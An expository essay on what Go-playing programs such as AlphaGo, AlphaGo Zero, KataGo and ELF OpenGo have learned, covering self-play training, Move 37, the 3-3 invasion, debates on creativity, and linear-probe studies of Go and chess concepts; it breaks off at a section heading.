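# What Go Programs Have Learned, and Whether They Can Explain or Teach It

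## How Go programs learn, and what it would mean for one to have a concept

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with playing Go, a board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. In 2014 the best programs still played at the level of strong amateurs. Between 2016 and 2017, programs that had learned largely or entirely from games against themselves became stronger than every human player, partly by using moves that professionals had never considered or had long rejected. These programs output moves and numbers but no explanations, so players and researchers have asked whether the programs have formed concepts, whether people can extract them, and whether a program can pass them on by explaining or teaching. A concept here is a way of grouping positions or moves that is relevant to good play and applies across many different boards.

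### The game and its terms

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent removes a stone or connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass, and the game ends when both players pass in succession. Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. The ko rule forbids a capture that would restore the board to its position before the opponent's last move, so the players cannot capture back and forth forever.

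Almost everything else is know-how, and Go players have a large vocabulary for it. A *liberty* is an empty point next to a group. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in the corner. A group is in *atari* when it has one liberty left and the opponent is threatening to capture it. The corner stone is in atari once the opponent takes one of the two points beside it.

A *ladder* is a chain of ataris. The attacker puts a stone in atari, and the defender extends it by one stone, which gives it two liberties. The attacker then takes one of those liberties from the other side, putting the stones in atari again. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the defender runs out of room and loses them all. But if one of the defender's own stones lies in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker's stones scattered and weak.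 The outcome of a ladder that starts in the lower left corner can therefore depend on a single stone near the upper right.

An *eye* is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group surrounds. A group with only one eye dies once the opponent has sealed it off, because the opponent can fill the eye last and take away the group's final liberty. A group with two separate eyes is *alive*, meaning it is permanently safe from capture. The opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, and a stone played in either one alone would have no liberties, which most rules forbid.

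*Sente* is the initiative, and a sente move is one the opponent must answer. A move that threatens to kill a ten-stone group is usually sente, since the opponent saves the group and the first player is then free to play elsewhere. A *joseki* is an established sequence of moves in a corner. In one well-known family, Black has a stone on the fourth line from both edges, White plays diagonally underneath it, and White takes the corner while Black gets a wall facing the centre. The weaker player places *handicap stones* before the game starts to even the chances. An amateur facing a professional might begin with four black stones, one in each corner.

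### Networks, search and self-play

A Go program cannot work through every possible game. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts a game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It avoided searching the whole tree by combining a limited search with two neural networks. The *policy network* gives each legal move a probability of being best, and the *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. The policy network first learned from human play, by imitating about 30 million moves by strong players, and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself (Dean, 2026).

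Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network with two outputs, which replace the two older networks and keep their names. For a position *s*, the network returns a list of move probabilities **p** and a value *v* between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). Its internal settings are random at first, and so are its moves.

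Before each move the program runs a *tree search*, which means that it looks ahead through possible continuations under the guidance of the network. (The full name, Monte Carlo tree search, is a relic of older programs that played random games to the end.) The search starts from the current position many times over, 1,600 times per move in AlphaGo Zero's training. On each pass it goes down the tree of continuations, at every step picking the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the running average of every move on the path. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the score of a move *a* in this form:

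$$V(a) + c \, P(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(a)}$$

*V(a)* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after the move, *P(a)* is the move's probability from the policy network, *N(a)* is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of tries across all moves, and *c* is a constant, here 1.1. Suppose that after 100 tries move A has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.50, while move B has a probability of 0.1, 20 visits and an average of 0.56. A scores about 0.58 and B about 0.61, so the search tries B next. B's higher average now outweighs the policy network's strong preference for A.

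At the end, the program plays according to how often the search visited each move. Those visit counts also become the lesson. In *self-play*, the program plays both sides of millions of games, and for every position it stores the search's distribution of visits, **π**, together with the eventual result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce

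$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the value towards the game's actual outcome, and the second pulls the policy towards the result of the search. The third, in which *c* is a different constant, only keeps the settings from growing too large. If the policy gave a move 10 per cent and the search spent three quarters of its visits on it, training raises the 10 per cent. The next round of games uses the improved network, so its searches are better and give the network better targets to learn from. AlphaGo Zero trained this way on 4.9 million games in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

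This procedure trains the network only to match a set of visit counts and predict a win or a loss, so the network never has to produce words or reasons. It can use whatever internal means training finds. If some of those means correspond to ideas that Go players have, or could have, that is a by-product.

Strength also comes from both the network and the search, which matters to anyone looking for a concept. Silver and colleagues rated a larger version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. The same network without any search, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. So the network alone holds a great deal of knowledge about Go, which is a good reason to look inside it, but much of the program's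 superhuman strength appears only when it searches.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced soon afterwards, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. DeepMind did not release these programs, so most outside research relies on open ones. Leela Zero, first released in 2017, is a close reproduction of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers trained on their own computers. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest freely available Go program. Volunteers were still training it in September 2026. Wu reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open version of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation for training.

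Part of that saving comes from training KataGo's network to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board, as well as the winner. According to Wu, a bare loss leaves the network to "guess" which part of the position was to blame, whereas the ownership target shows where the misjudgement lay. Nothing else in the training of these programs comes closer to giving a reason, but the ownership target shows only that the lower right corner, for example, went to White, without showing why Black's stones there died.

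People who study with KataGo mostly see two figures. The *win rate* is the program's estimate of the chance of winning, and the *score lead* is its estimate of the margin in points. The same score lead can go with very different win rates. A player who is half a point ahead with no points left to contest has a win rate of 100 per cent, while a player with the same lead in the opening has a win rate close to 50 per cent.

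### Four tests for having a concept

A Go program can play strongly overall and still be weak in almost any particular part of the game, so its strength does not show that it has learned a particular concept. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, but Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, found that it never fully mastered ladders, which beginners learn in their first weeks. Some researchers have nonetheless inferred concepts from strong play. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained networks to predict expert moves, found that they could consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known older program, and concluded that "high level principles of the game were learned". Silver and colleagues likewise credit AlphaGo Zero with a sophisticated understanding of life and death, sente, influence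 and other matters, based on the games it played.

Something more specific is needed, and four tests cover most of what people mean when they say that a program has a concept they could gain:

1. Reading: someone can tell from the program's internal activity whether the concept applies to the position, for instance with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out a named property.
2. Use: the program relies on that information when it chooses a move. Researchers can check this with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one input into the processing of another to see what it causes.
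3. Changed boards: the program still applies the concept correctly when the position is turned round, shifted, or altered by a stone that ought to change the answer.
4. Teaching: a person or another program receives the concept and then plays better, including in positions that were not part of the lesson.

The first three concern whether the program has the concept, and the last concerns whether anyone else can have it. They need not come in order, since a player could pick up an idea from a program's games and improve without anyone having looked inside the network.

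Ladders are a good example of how the tests can give different results. A player can work out exactly whether a ladder succeeds, and people learn the idea from a few examples. Ladders are awkward for the usual kind of Go network, which is *convolutional*, meaning that each layer combines information about a point with information about nearby points. Information about a distant stone therefore has to pass through several layers. In Leela Zero it moves at most two points per block of layers, so a stone twelve lines away cannot affect the judgement of a ladder until the sixth block. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only "much later in training" than other basics.

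Even the reading test can be passed to different degrees. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) froze two networks and trained only a small added output to predict whether the defender would escape from a ladder. On 166,500 new examples, half of them escapes, the prediction was right 59 per cent of the time for a purely convolutional network and 80 per cent for one that also had Transformer layers, which can relate distant points directly. Ju and colleagues counted every undecided answer as wrong, so the 59 per cent is a little better than it looks next to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Both networks had learned from human games rather than self-play, so the results do not apply directly to AlphaGo Zero's descendants. They also do not show whether either network used the information when picking its moves.

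A program may not use a concept that an observer can find in its network. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) studied how Leela Zero judges ladders and found several channels, board-shaped grids of numbers inside the network, that seemed to play the ladder out move by move. But when Du tested those channels, they had no causal effect on the network's choice.

Another channel in the same network passes the use test but fails when the board is changed. Its early activity largely determines whether Leela Zero favours continuing a ladder. Copying that activity from a board where a stone blocks the ladder's path to a board where none does produces most of the shift needed to reverse that preference. Du then moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder. The network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel's activity stayed nearly the same. The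 channel strongly affects decisions about ladders without indicating whether one is present, so it would be wrong to label it "the ladder concept".

ELF OpenGo shows a similar gap in a whole program. Tian and colleagues tracked how it handled 100 ladder positions during training. Its play improved, got worse and then recovered, but it still made mistakes late in training, even with four times the usual amount of search. They suspect that the network memorised specific situations because it lacked a structure suited to ladders. They did not look inside the network to check, but memorisation would fit a program that plays ladders correctly in many positions and goes wrong when the stones are somewhere new. The professionals sometimes benefited from such weaknesses during their games but could not hold on to the advantage.

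KataGo gets ladders right in a different way. Its designer gave it a hand-written routine that works out whether a ladder succeeds and feeds the answer into the network along with the position of the stones. Because the routine follows the actual stones, it works on boards that nobody has seen before, which ELF OpenGo could not reliably handle. But the user still gets a move, a win rate and a score lead. Someone who did not know about ladders could ask KataGo about twenty of them, get a sound verdict each time, and still have no method for the next one unless they worked out the zigzag themselves. A human teacher would tell them to follow the path across the board and see whose stone it meets first.

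## New moves in the game records

At first, most players could judge the programs only by their moves. From these, many concluded that the programs had found strategic ideas new to Go. The evidence began with a single move in March 2016 and grew stronger over the next year and a half, as players noticed unfamiliar ways of playing that recurred from game to game.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Lee had a white stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board, and on move 37 AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line, at P10. This move, called a *shoulder hit*, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. The opponent usually extends underneath and gains territory along the side, while the other player gets a line of stones facing the centre. Shoulder hits against third-line stones are common. But players learn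 to use the third line for territory and the fourth for *influence*, the effect of stones on the area around them, so a shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone gives the opponent an extra row of territory.

*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) reports that one match commentator called the move very strange and another thought it was a mistake. In Coconote's transcript of the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, one speaker says, "It's just bad. We don't know why." Neither the experts who rejected the move nor the program that chose it gave a reason. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply.

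After the game David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, checked the program's figures and found that it had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. As Dean explains, that number comes from the first version of the policy network, which had learned only to imitate strong players on an online server. It estimates how often such players would choose the move, not how good or original the move is. Most of the probability in any position goes to a few moves, so many pointless ones must rate just as low. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but a creative move must also be effective.

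AlphaGo could choose a move that its own network rated so low because its search formula gives each move a bonus that rises with the move's probability and shrinks each time the search tries it. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.3 and another a probability of 0.0001. Once the search has tried the first about 3,000 times, the untried second move has an equally large bonus. If the search then tries the second move and the positions that follow evaluate well, the move's average value rises and the search keeps returning to it. Those evaluations came partly from a value network trained on AlphaGo's games against itself, so they could favour a move that the imitated players would never have considered. In the same Google Arts & Culture feature, Fan Hui describes AlphaGo's decisions as unencumbered by human tradition and teaching. That description fits AlphaGo Zero better than the version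 that played move 37, whose search started from the moves people were likely to play.

The move's value became clearer as the game went on. Fan Hui, who was advising DeepMind by then, says in the documentary that it made all the earlier stones work together like a network. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) explains how. At move 15 AlphaGo had threatened to cut between two white stones, which players normally do much later and only after extending along the bottom. AlphaGo added a stone there at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 made the whole plan work, leaving Black with about 10 points of territory in an area where the early threat had looked premature. Lee eventually resigned, and Hassabis calls the move critical to the win.

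AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move as AlphaGo. KataGo learned from its own games, not AlphaGo's, so the move was probably not a fluke, although two programs with similar networks and search could share a mistake.

Lee himself said that he had thought AlphaGo worked by calculating probabilities, and that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

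### The invasion under the corner stone

A single move in one game cannot show that a program has learned a concept, because a concept has to apply across many positions. The early invasion at the 3-3 point is better evidence because AlphaGo played it repeatedly. The 3-3 point is on the third line from both edges, one step diagonally toward the corner from the *star point*, where players often put their first stone in a corner. The invasion starts the joseki mentioned earlier that trades the corner for a wall.

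Professionals used to object to invading the corner early because the owner of the corner stone gets a wall, which they thought was worth far more than the corner while most of the board was still empty. Lin (2017), in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, explains that players considered the invasion only when the usual approaches from outside were unattractive, for example because the owner already had stones along both sides. Anyone who invaded under a lone corner stone would have faced ridicule.

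In January 2017 a version of AlphaGo named Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals and played the early invasion in two of them. The professional Michael Redmond, in the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), counted about 40 early invasions in a later series of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself. According to Redmond, this version invaded whenever there was no urgent fighting elsewhere.

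AlphaGo also changed the continuation. In the textbook sequence, the invader finishes by bending a stone around the end of the opponent's row of stones on the second line. The opponent blocks it, the invader connects the stone to the rest of the group, and the opponent protects the remaining weak point in the wall. Players made these two exchanges automatically, but AlphaGo left them out, so the wall keeps its weak point. Baker and Fan (2017) write in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that the corner is slightly less secure as a result, but the opponent cannot stop the invader from both escaping along the side and finishing the sequence later, so one of the two is always available.

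Explanations of the invasion differed. Baker and Fan, who both worked on AlphaGo, say the invader gains territory and gives up only moderate influence. The professionals who first experimented with the invasion let the opponent have the wall, made sure they ended in sente, and used the free move to place a stone that limited what the wall could do. Later, the professional Li Zhe proposed that the invasion takes away the corner stone's *base*, the space near the edge where a group can make eyes. On this view, the wall is a group in need of help, and the invader should attack it. Li Zhe tried this against Li Xuanhao, invading at move 7 and hinting at an attack on the wall with a stone at move 15. Lin judged that by move 25 it was hard to tell which side was attacking.

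Many professionals soon took up the invasion. In October 2017, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* reported that their experiments with it had not yet produced consistent wins, and that no one fully understood how some of AlphaGo's tactics led to victory.

AlphaGo also let its opponent have a wall in other sequences. Baker and Fan report that in the "Magic Sword", a famously complicated family of joseki, it often took territory in return for a powerful wall that most players would have refused to give. It then approached the wall, which could become a target if the opponent did not reinforce it. In another game, AlphaGo played six stones side by side along the second line, where, according to a Go saying, "there is only defeat". These stones made only 4 points of territory and gave White strength and influence, but they kept White's stones separated, and AlphaGo slowly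 wore down White's influence from the top and bottom.

The shapes in these games differ, so a single memorised corner sequence cannot account for all of them. Baker and Fan conclude that the value of influence depends entirely on context. The games suggest that a wall is worth less than players used to think if the opponent can still attack it or reduce its effect, but AlphaGo sometimes favoured influence. In one game, when White held three corners and AlphaGo had little secure territory, AlphaGo made an exchange that strengthened White in order to increase its own influence. A program could play this way because it had a finer concept of influence than human players had, or because it evaluated each position well without any such concept.

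### Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found and dropped

Master had started from human games, so its new moves might have been refinements of what people already played, but AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver and colleagues report that after three hours of self-play training it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. A game they published from 70 hours had several simultaneous battles and a complicated ko fight, and White won by half a point.

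"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" records when five joseki (standard corner sequences) common among professionals first occurred in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, counting rotated and mirrored versions as the same. It also records which corner sequence the program played most often in each round of 25,000 games. After 10 hours of training, the favourite was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in a form that professionals also played. The program later came to prefer a new variation.

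The first appearance of a sequence in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games is weak evidence that the sequence is good. During the first 30 moves of each game, the program picked moves at random in proportion to how often its search had visited them, and its designers added noise to the network's probabilities so that the search would try unusual moves. Over millions of games, many sequences would turn up by chance. Frequency is better evidence, because a sequence becomes the favourite only if the search keeps choosing it. But the program was playing both sides, so the 3-3 invasion at 47 hours had to succeed only against the replies AlphaGo Zero was making at that stage. A poor move can also be the favourite for a while, as the weak corner move was at 10 hours.

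A sequence can also recur because a program has stored an answer to one familiar shape. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* describes a corner position from about 5 of 20 published games against the version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero answered a 3-3 invasion there the same way every time, by sacrificing a stone to capture the invading one. Because the corner is nearly the same each time, these games are weaker evidence of a general idea than the varied cases in which AlphaGo gave up a wall.

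Still, AlphaGo Zero learned the 3-3 invasion after starting from random play, so the move is hard to dismiss as an accident of Master's training. It also rediscovered much of what professionals do. Silver and colleagues found that its network's top choice matched the professional's move in 49.0 per cent of positions from professional games. A network of the same design trained to imitate human players matched 54.3 per cent, yet AlphaGo Zero was far stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

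### From a new move to a new concept

A new move shows that a program evaluates some position differently from people. The move reflects a new concept only if that difference comes from a way of grouping positions that the program also uses elsewhere.

The new moves might come from search rather than learned knowledge. A program could find move 37 by examining thousands of continuations from that one position, without learning anything it could use in the next game. This objection is strongest for move 37, because AlphaGo's network trained to imitate human play gave the move a very low probability, which the search had to overcome. The objection is weaker for the 3-3 invasion. AlphaGo Zero's policy network learns from the search, so a move that the search keeps selecting becomes one that the network suggests before any search begins. Even at move 37, the search depended on a value network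 that had to evaluate positions it had never seen, which takes general knowledge of some kind.

Game records cannot separate the networks' contribution from the search's, because every move in them comes from both together. To apply the test of changed boards to the network alone, someone would have to switch off the search and use pairs of boards that differ by a stone or two, with the invasion good on one and bad on the other. The published games do not contain such pairs.

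People also supply the reasons for the programs' moves afterwards. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan discusses a self-play game in which Black makes an extra exchange in one corner before setting up a standard opening. He asks two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, what the exchange is for, and they reply that it is unusual but loses nothing. A student learns from this that the exchange is playable, but not why anyone would want it. Redmond's rule about invading when there is no urgent fighting is more useful, but it is Redmond's summary of the games, and the program may be distinguishing positions in some other way that usually leads to the same moves.

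Human players often cannot give reasons for their moves either. Hassabis notes that top professionals frequently say they played a move because it "felt right", yet few people would deny that they have concepts of Go. Players can also test an explanation that comes after the game. If Li Zhe is right about the corner stone's base, attacking the wall should work in new games. Success would show that Li Zhe's idea is sound, but AlphaGo might have been relying on something else. Lin regretted that the program could communicate only by playing moves, and thought that Go theory would take another leap if the program could explain its ideas.

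Another objection is that AlphaGo's methods are simple and not new. In the documentary, one of its engineers calls it "really a very, very simple program" while discussing commentators who had begun, without noticing, to call it "he" and "she". Dean broadly agrees, in the sense that AlphaGo combined existing learning and search methods on a very large scale and with careful engineering. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* likewise says AlphaGo's algorithms contain no genuinely novel insights.

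A simple training method can produce a very complicated network, so the simplicity of the training doesn't rule out concepts. Wikipedia's article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of the program's creators, who describes its moves as "an emergent phenomenon from the training". This isn't evidence of concepts, because what emerges could be an enormous stock of special cases. ELF OpenGo's persistent mistakes with ladders suggest that training sometimes produces such a stock. AlphaGo's search examines possible future boards, and nothing in it examines the program's own reasoning, so Silver's statement that AlphaGo discovered move 37 "through its own process of introspection and analysis" isn't evidence of concepts either.

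### Creativity and insight

Philosophers have discussed the same games in terms of creativity. Many of them use Margaret Boden's definition, which counts an idea or artefact as creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, accepts that AlphaGo's play meets this standard and asks whether the program solves problems the way animals do when psychologists credit them with insight.

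Two abilities are central to that research. One is working through a plan mentally before trying it. In a well-known experiment, a raven faced food hanging from a long string. After a few pecks at the string, it pulled up a length, held it down with a foot, and repeated these steps without error until it reached the food. The other is reasoning from general properties, such as rigidity or weight, that apply far beyond the problem at hand. People who have to fix a candle to a wall with only matches and a box of tacks seldom think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they see it only as a container. Psychologists call this *functional fixedness*.

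Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its tree search tries out moves in simulated games before choosing one, and the exploration bonus takes it beyond moves that have worked in the past. AlphaGo lacks the second ability. It learned from standard 19-by-19 Go with fixed rules, and its knowledge does not transfer even to closely related games. Tibetan Go awards extra points to a player who occupies all four corner points. A human player can adjust to this rule at once, but AlphaGo cannot play the variant successfully. KataGo is more flexible because it trained on several board sizes and sets of rules, but its knowledge is still confined to Go.

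This is stronger evidence against animal-like insight than against concepts of Go. A player's concept of a ladder doesn't help with hanging a candle, but that isn't a flaw in the concept. Tibetan Go is a more relevant case. Someone who understands why corners are valuable in ordinary Go can work out how the new rule changes their value, but AlphaGo's evaluations have the old rules built in, and it has no way to revise them.

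Halina's account of animal research also shows the risk of inferring understanding from a single impressive performance. In 2002 a New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift out a small bucket of food. Researchers thought she might understand how hooks work. But Betty sometimes tried to use the wrong end of a tool she had just modified, and later studies found that these crows naturally make hooked tools. Researchers had to examine her mistakes and rule out other explanations before they could interpret her success. Move 37 needs the same scrutiny, and researchers may learn more about a program's concepts from the games where it goes wrong than from its brilliant wins.

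Lee (2024) argues in *8 years later* that Go has so many possible board configurations that AlphaGo must be creative and not merely good at calculating. A program does have to choose which configurations to examine, but AlphaGo's two networks are designed to make that choice, and whether they make it creatively is disputed.

Halina nonetheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, the most radical of Boden's three kinds. The other two are combining familiar ideas in a new way and finding something new within an existing *conceptual space*, which Boden defines as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. Transformational creativity changes the space itself. Halina argues that AlphaGo did this by overturning beliefs about Go, such as the one about the second line, that had worked well enough for so long that players had stopped questioning them. Such proverbs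 help people learn and remember, but they can also produce functional fixedness. Lee, whom Halina quotes, said AlphaGo had shown that moves people thought creative "were actually conventional".

In Boden's definition, the space is a way of thinking about the game shared by a community of players, not the set of legal moves. AlphaGo could therefore transform it even though move 37 was legal before 2016 and the rules have not changed. AlphaGo's games led the community to revise its theory of the corner, and Halina has good grounds for calling that a transformation. But people such as Li Zhe did the revising, and they had to work out for themselves what the invasion was for. AlphaGo could have prompted the revision whether or not it had a concept of its own.

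## Reading human Go terms out of a network

Researchers can switch off the search, show the network a board, and examine its internal activity. They usually use a linear probe to look in that activity for a named human concept, such as an eye or a ko.

### How a linear probe works

The researcher first freezes the network, so that nothing in it changes during the experiment. They then feed it many thousands of positions and record one layer's activity for each as a long list of numbers, **z**. Each position also needs a label, which is 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it does not. On part of the data the researcher fits a *logistic regression*, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

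$$P(\text{label} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b)}}$$

Fitting means finding the weights **w** and the constant *b* that best match the labels. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The researcher then scores the probe on positions not used in the fitting, and repeats the procedure for the other layers.

The formula is deliberately limited to a weighted sum, which can succeed only if the network's numbers already represent the concept in a simple form. A more powerful formula could learn to recognise eyes by itself from any description of the board, so its success would reveal little about the network.

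Researchers often score probes by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random position with the label than to a random position without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The percentage of correct answers would be misleading for rare labels. If a word appears in 3 per cent of comments, a probe that always answers "no" is right 97 per cent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

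A high probe score also has to be compared with a baseline. Every fact about a position follows from the stones and the rules, so a network cannot add information, only make some of it easier to extract. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) points out that an encrypted image contains as much information as the original, although nobody can see what it shows. Some concepts are easy to extract from the start. According to Wu, KataGo's input marks every stone that has one, two or three liberties, so a probe could find ataris before the network had computed anything. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on the raw input, or on an untrained network with random settings.

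### Go terms in two networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from written comments on games. The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran from 1994 to 2016, where stronger players commented on individual moves in games that members sent in. Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 of these games on full-sized boards, with 458,182 comments, typically about 14 words long. They labeled each position according to which of the 30 most common Go terms appeared in its comment. As a control, they did the same with 60 ordinary words, such as "the", "better" and "looking".

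They probed two policy networks. One had learned by imitation from 228,000 games, using Clark and Storkey's design, and had reached the rank of 1 kyu on an online server, a solid amateur level just below the dan grades. The other was ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play. For each word, Tomlin and colleagues fitted probes to every layer and reported the AUC from the best one. These are some of the results:

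| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone that has approached a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| joseki | established corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| wall | line of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
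| eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| shape | quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| up | toward the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| opponents | (control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

As a group, the Go terms were easier to predict than the control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). They were also easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design, so some of this predictability came from training.

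The control word "opponents" makes these scores harder to interpret, though. In ELF OpenGo only "pincer" scored higher, and nobody supposes that the network has a concept matching the word "opponents". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the word tends to occur alongside certain Go concepts. Some of the Go terms may also score well because of what they occur alongside. Reviewers probably write "fuseki", "joseki" and "pincer" mostly in the opening, when there are few stones on the board, so a probe that did little more than count stones could score well on all three.

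Many of the other scores look low, largely because of the comments. Reviewers often discuss things that did not happen, and they leave out eyes and ataris that both players can see. For example, one reviewer criticises White's shape and adds that a more solid move would leave Black no sente moves, so the position gets the label for sente because of a move that White did not play.

A hypothetical example shows how much such noise can lower a score. Suppose a network always detects whether a board contains an eye, and half of all boards contain one. Reviewers use the word "eye" in 4 per cent of their comments on boards with an eye and 1 per cent of those on boards without one. A probe that reads the network without error would then have an AUC of only 0.65, close to what "eye" scored in the imitation network.

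Tomlin and colleagues could check the effect for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, because they also wrote rules that find these directly on the board. A wall, for example, is four or more stones of one colour in a row. Probes for these rule-based labels averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, while probes for the 30 words averaged 0.68 and 0.70. So the modest score for the word "wall" does not mean that the networks represent lines of stones poorly. Sente and shape are too loosely defined for a rule, so they can't be checked this way. A score of 0.63 could mean that a network barely represents sente, or that it represents sente well but reviewers mention it irregularly.

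Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns, even though the rule for labeling them ignores whether the group eventually escapes, which a player would want to know. The rule marks a group's last liberty if a stone there would give the group exactly two liberties. The ladder probe by Ju and colleagues had the harder task of predicting whether the group escapes.

The two networks' scores are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97. This could mean that imitation and self-play lead to the same human concepts, or it could result from using the same labels for both sets of probes, since a word that reviewers use carelessly will score badly whatever the network. ELF OpenGo is far stronger than the other network, which plays like a good club player, yet their average scores for the 30 words differ by only 0.02, so these probes barely measure whatever ELF OpenGo has learned that the weaker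 network has not.

The largest differences were for "ko", "eye", "atari" and "overplay". Tomlin and colleagues think the first three may arise because the networks' inputs represent ko and liberties differently. That is a little surprising for atari, because only the weaker network's input lists the liberties. Playing strength is another possible explanation.

The rule-based patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, and the words in later ones. A row of four stones can be recognized from a small area, while a reviewer's reason for writing "overplay" may depend on much of the board. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers contain high-level abstractions similar to those in the comments. That is plausible, but the network also selects its move in the later layers, and reviewers mostly comment on moves. A probe could be detecting the network's candidate moves and predicting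 the comment from them.

### When concepts appear during training

Labels are cleaner in chess. Stockfish 8, an older version of a leading chess program, has hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety and *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move), so a computer can label any position without a commentator. McGrath and colleagues used these formulas along with 116 concepts they programmed themselves, including forks and pins. They probed all 20 blocks of AlphaZero's chess network at many points in a training run of a million steps, using positions from human games. Their results show which concepts become readable, at what stage of training and how deep in the network.

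Probes for concepts with a numerical value were scored by r², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, the score was almost zero early in training and began to rise after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe of the network's activations after ten blocks accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation. Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

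McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value network's output from a handful of human concepts. *Material*, the total worth of each side's pieces, became useful at around 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 and later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik found a similar order in the games. Before seeing these measurements, he studied 100 games between the versions from 16,000 and 32,000 steps and judged that the earlier one had only a crude understanding of material. The main difference he saw between the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

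This agreement is stronger evidence than a high probe score from a finished network, because it links what the probes detect to changes in how the program plays. But it shows only that the two change at the same time. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and cannot show that a concept causes a move.

In the trained network, threats and the difference in piece counts were easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read in later ones. The later blocks may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept, especially if the researcher probed only the last layer.

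### Readable and used

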